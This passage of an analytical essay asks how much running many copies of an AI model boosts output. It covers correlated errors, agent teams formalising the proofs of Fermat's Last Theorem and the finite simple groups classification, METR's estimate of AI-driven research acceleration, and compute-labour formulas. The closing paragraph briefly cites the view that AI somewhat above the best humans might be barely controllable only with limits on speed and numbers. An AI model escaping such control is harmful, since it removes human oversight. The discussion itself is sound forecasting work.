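The theorem example assumed that attempts are independent, but copies of one model have the same training and tend to fail on the same problems. Suppose a model solves 1% of a set of problems with a single attempt at each. If it has a 1% chance of solving any given problem on each attempt, a hundred attempts at each will solve about 63% of them. If it always solves the same 1% and always fails at the rest, a hundred attempts will still solve 1%.

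Sharing mistakes also limits how much copies gain by pooling their opinions. If *N* copies each estimate some quantity, and the errors of any two copies have a correlation of *ρ*, their average is as accurate as the average of

*N* / (1 + (*N* − 1)*ρ*)

independent estimates of the same quality. With *ρ* at 0.2, a value chosen only for illustration, ten copies are worth 3.6 independent estimators. Twenty thousand copies are worth five.

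People in a team also share mistakes, but they differ more in training and experience than copies of an AI do, so one member can often cover for another's weakness. In the ten-step job where the AI usually failed at one step, running more copies of that AI would not have fixed that step. Similarly, if one copy of Claude Fable 5.1 neglects to repeat an experiment, a second copy reviewing its work might well miss this.

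Companies can give copies different instructions, information and tools to make them less alike, but it is unclear how well this works. According to Genewein and colleagues, human groups are cleverer than their members partly because people specialise, whereas today's teams of AI agents often gain from working in parallel rather than from specialising. They consider it an open question whether a group of copies of one language model can achieve the same kind of collective gain.

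An outside check catches some mistakes that all the copies share. If a computer verifies every line of a proof, it will reject a false step even if 20,000 copies believe it. But the copies could still all get stuck at the same place, or correctly prove a slightly different theorem from the one they were supposed to prove.

### Teams of agents in mathematics

The clearest recent successes of AI teams come from formalisation, which means rewriting a proof in such detail that a computer can check every step. Fermat's Last Theorem, which Andrew Wiles proved in 1995, says that no positive whole numbers satisfy *aⁿ* + *bⁿ* = *cⁿ* when *n* is greater than 2. Mathematicians led by Kevin Buzzard of Imperial College London began formalising the proof in 2024 and expected the work to take years. In 2026 dozens of agents running Anthropic's Claude finished the formalisation in 11 days, with only occasional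 instructions from one researcher, Tianyi Peng. They proved about 30,300 intermediate theorems and wrote about six billion tokens (pieces of words), or roughly 200,000 per theorem.

In the first attempts, dozens of capable agents did well for a while, then lost track of the state of the project and stopped working together effectively. They succeeded after Peng moved them to Prove2Me, a platform that keeps a shared map of which theorems depend on which. The agents used the map to decide what to prove next, and searched plain-language descriptions of existing theorems to avoid proving the same thing twice. The exponent *λ* therefore depends partly on how the copies are organised, which a curve for individual workers leaves out.

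An even larger project followed in October. Axiom's *Formalizing the Enormous Theorem* (2026) describes a computer-checked proof of the classification of finite simple groups, a complete list of the building blocks of a basic kind of symmetry. About 100 mathematicians wrote the original proof, which runs to about 15,000 pages. Dozens of agents formalised it in 24 days and produced 43.1 million lines of code. Engineers and mathematicians directed the agents, so people did more here than in the Fermat project. *The Classification of Finite Simple Groups, formalized in Lean*, the project's website by Cureton, Ilin and colleagues, lists 31 contributors. It also reports a flaw in one published argument, which the new proof avoids by using a different one.

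A group based mainly at Tsinghua University had been working towards the same classification with a system called FormaTheoria. 韩 (2026) reported in *AI写下近百万行代码，挑战核验规模庞大的数学证明工程* that the system formalised four of the theorems leading to the classification between January and August. Running independent tasks in parallel made the work 4.2 times as fast as doing them one by one. The system made some changes one at a time because they could affect the whole project and cause conflicts.

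The structure of the mathematics could also limit how much extra agents speed up the work. The last of the four theorems rested on 30,298 statements, and the longest chain of dependencies among them had 458 levels. If every statement took equally long and had to wait for the ones it depended on, no number of agents could work more than 66 times as fast as one. Formalisers can get around this because, once they know exactly what a theorem states, one agent can build on it before another has proved it.

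This trick is much less useful in original research, where a mathematician usually doesn't know the intermediate theorems in advance. Formalisation is close to the best possible case for copies because the plan already exists, the work divides into thousands of pieces and a computer catches the errors. The Next Web's *The man paid to prove Fermat by hand says Claude did it* reports that a mathematician with a five-year grant to formalise Fermat's Last Theorem thinks the result reveals a great deal about formalisation but nothing about mathematics. OpenAI's hundreds of results on open problems are better evidence that AI can find new proofs, but the company mostly gave its model a single prompt per problem, so they are weaker evidence of how well copies work together.

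### Faster AI research

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides evidence from a less tidy kind of work. A small team spent 11 weeks studying Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. According to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), the team estimated that the company's models were improving about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a plausible range of roughly 1.3 to 3 times. The team's main published measure was an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index.

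Lorica (2026), in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, notes that the estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how METR analyses the benchmarks, and falls to 1.4 when models from other companies are included. METR tentatively credits AI with about 80% of the current acceleration. Readers can't check much of the reasoning, because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative.

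A doubling of overall progress implies a much larger increase in research labour. Cotra (2026), who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, estimates this increase in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*. Models improve through better algorithms and more training compute. If only the algorithms are improving faster, they must be improving 2 to 3 times as fast for overall progress to double. Finding better algorithms takes both labour and experiments. If the two matter equally, algorithmic progress grows with the square root of labour, so labour must have risen by a factor of 4 to 9.

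Cotra raises this to around 10 times today, because faster research also uses up the easy ideas faster. Anthropic's staff informally report a gain of about 12 times. Cotra compares a tenfold gain to each researcher living through ten days for every day outside, and considers this far better than giving each of them a team of ten. If a team's output grew with the square root of its size, matching that speed by hiring would take a hundred times as many people. Cotra doubts that any amount of hiring would have worked.

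Part of the acceleration may come from more experiments. Tadepalli (2026), in *R&D compute explains much of Anthropic's acceleration*, uses a formula from Greenblatt:

progress in software ∝ labour^0.55 × research compute^0.45

If research compute stays the same, doubling progress takes about 3.5 times as much labour. If research compute also doubles, it takes only twice as much labour. Tadepalli argues that a company whose researchers become more productive has a strong reason to buy them more compute, and that allowing for this reduces AI's share of the acceleration to less than half. Lorica reports that METR was confident growth in training compute did not explain the speed-up, but compute for experiments is a separate input. AI has made a substantial contribution on either account.

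The doubling is good evidence against the view that a shortage of experiments would almost immediately stop extra labour from helping. Davidson (2026), in *Updates from METR report*, agrees but thinks the shortage could still limit progress later. Today's results can't settle whether it will, because quite different formulas give similar answers at modest levels of labour. With ten times the labour, Greenblatt's formula gives 3.5 times the progress, while a formula in which a quarter of the work takes a fixed time and the rest speeds up in proportion to labour gives 3.1 times. With a thousand times the labour, the first gives 45 times the progress and the second gives 4.

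METR's estimate also does not separate gains in the ability, speed and number of AI systems. Any of these gives a company more research labour, so a doubling in the pace of progress is weak evidence about how a single mind's output depends on its ability.

### Do numbers make a single mind's ability matter less?

Noah Smith argues on Noahpinion that AI could transform the economy even if it never becomes much cleverer than a person. The supply of human minds depends on the birth rate, which is falling, whereas a society can increase the supply of AI by reinvesting more of its output in data centres and robots. Smith compares this to discovering a way to manufacture more land in any city. He expects each person to direct an army of machines, which would amount to another industrial revolution, though he doesn't expect output to become infinite.

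Genewein and colleagues think that millions or billions of human-level AI systems, each running orders of magnitude faster than a person, would together count as superintelligence. Their standard for superintelligence is outperforming tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who work on one problem for ten years. They also estimate conservatively that the computing cost of a fixed amount of AI work falls by a factor of four each year. At that rate, work that costs $1 billion today would cost about $250,000 in six years, so copies could become plentiful even if the models stopped getting better.

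The economy has not yet changed in this way. Smith observes that productivity growth has been decent but not amazing and that most people still have their jobs, even though he considers AI already smarter than people. Copies may need more time, hardware and robots, or the slow steps in ordinary work may hold them back.

The opposing view is that extra copies and speed multiply any advantage in quality, so the shape of the ability-output curve matters as much as before. A rough calculation partly supports both sides. Greenblatt's increases are a thousand times as many copies and four times the speed. If output grows with the square root of the number of copies, research labour rises about 126-fold. With research compute held fixed, his formula gives about 14 times the progress.

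Meanwhile the AI goes from 4.5 to 11.7 SDs above the median AI researcher. The gain in research taste depends on which of the three earlier curves is right, since all of them fit the same two values for human researchers:

| Shape of the taste curve | Gain from taste | Gain from copies and speed | Combined gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exponential | 23 times | 14 times | 330 times |
| Straight line | 2.3 times | 14 times | 33 times |
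| S-curve | 1.1 times | 14 times | 16 times |

Smith's conclusion holds even on the S-curve, where further ability adds almost no output but research still becomes 16 times as productive. A forecaster who only wants to know whether AI will have a large effect may therefore not need the human curve. But the shape of the curve still changes the size of the forecast by a factor of 20, the same as for a single AI.

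The calculation treats the gains as independent, which is least realistic where fixed steps take up most of the time. In those cases the figure of 14 would shrink towards a limit, and the main way to go faster would be to choose experiments better. In formalisation, copies and speed can provide most of the progress, and an AI cleverer than the best mathematicians might finish only somewhat sooner.

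How much quality matters in a contest depends on the opponent. Against people without AI, an AI no cleverer than they are could win many contests through numbers and speed alone. Greenblatt thinks AI systems about 4 SDs above the best humans might just barely be controllable, but only if their speed and numbers are also substantially limited. Between two companies with similar amounts of hardware, the advantage from running many copies largely cancels out, and a difference in quality could decide the outcome.
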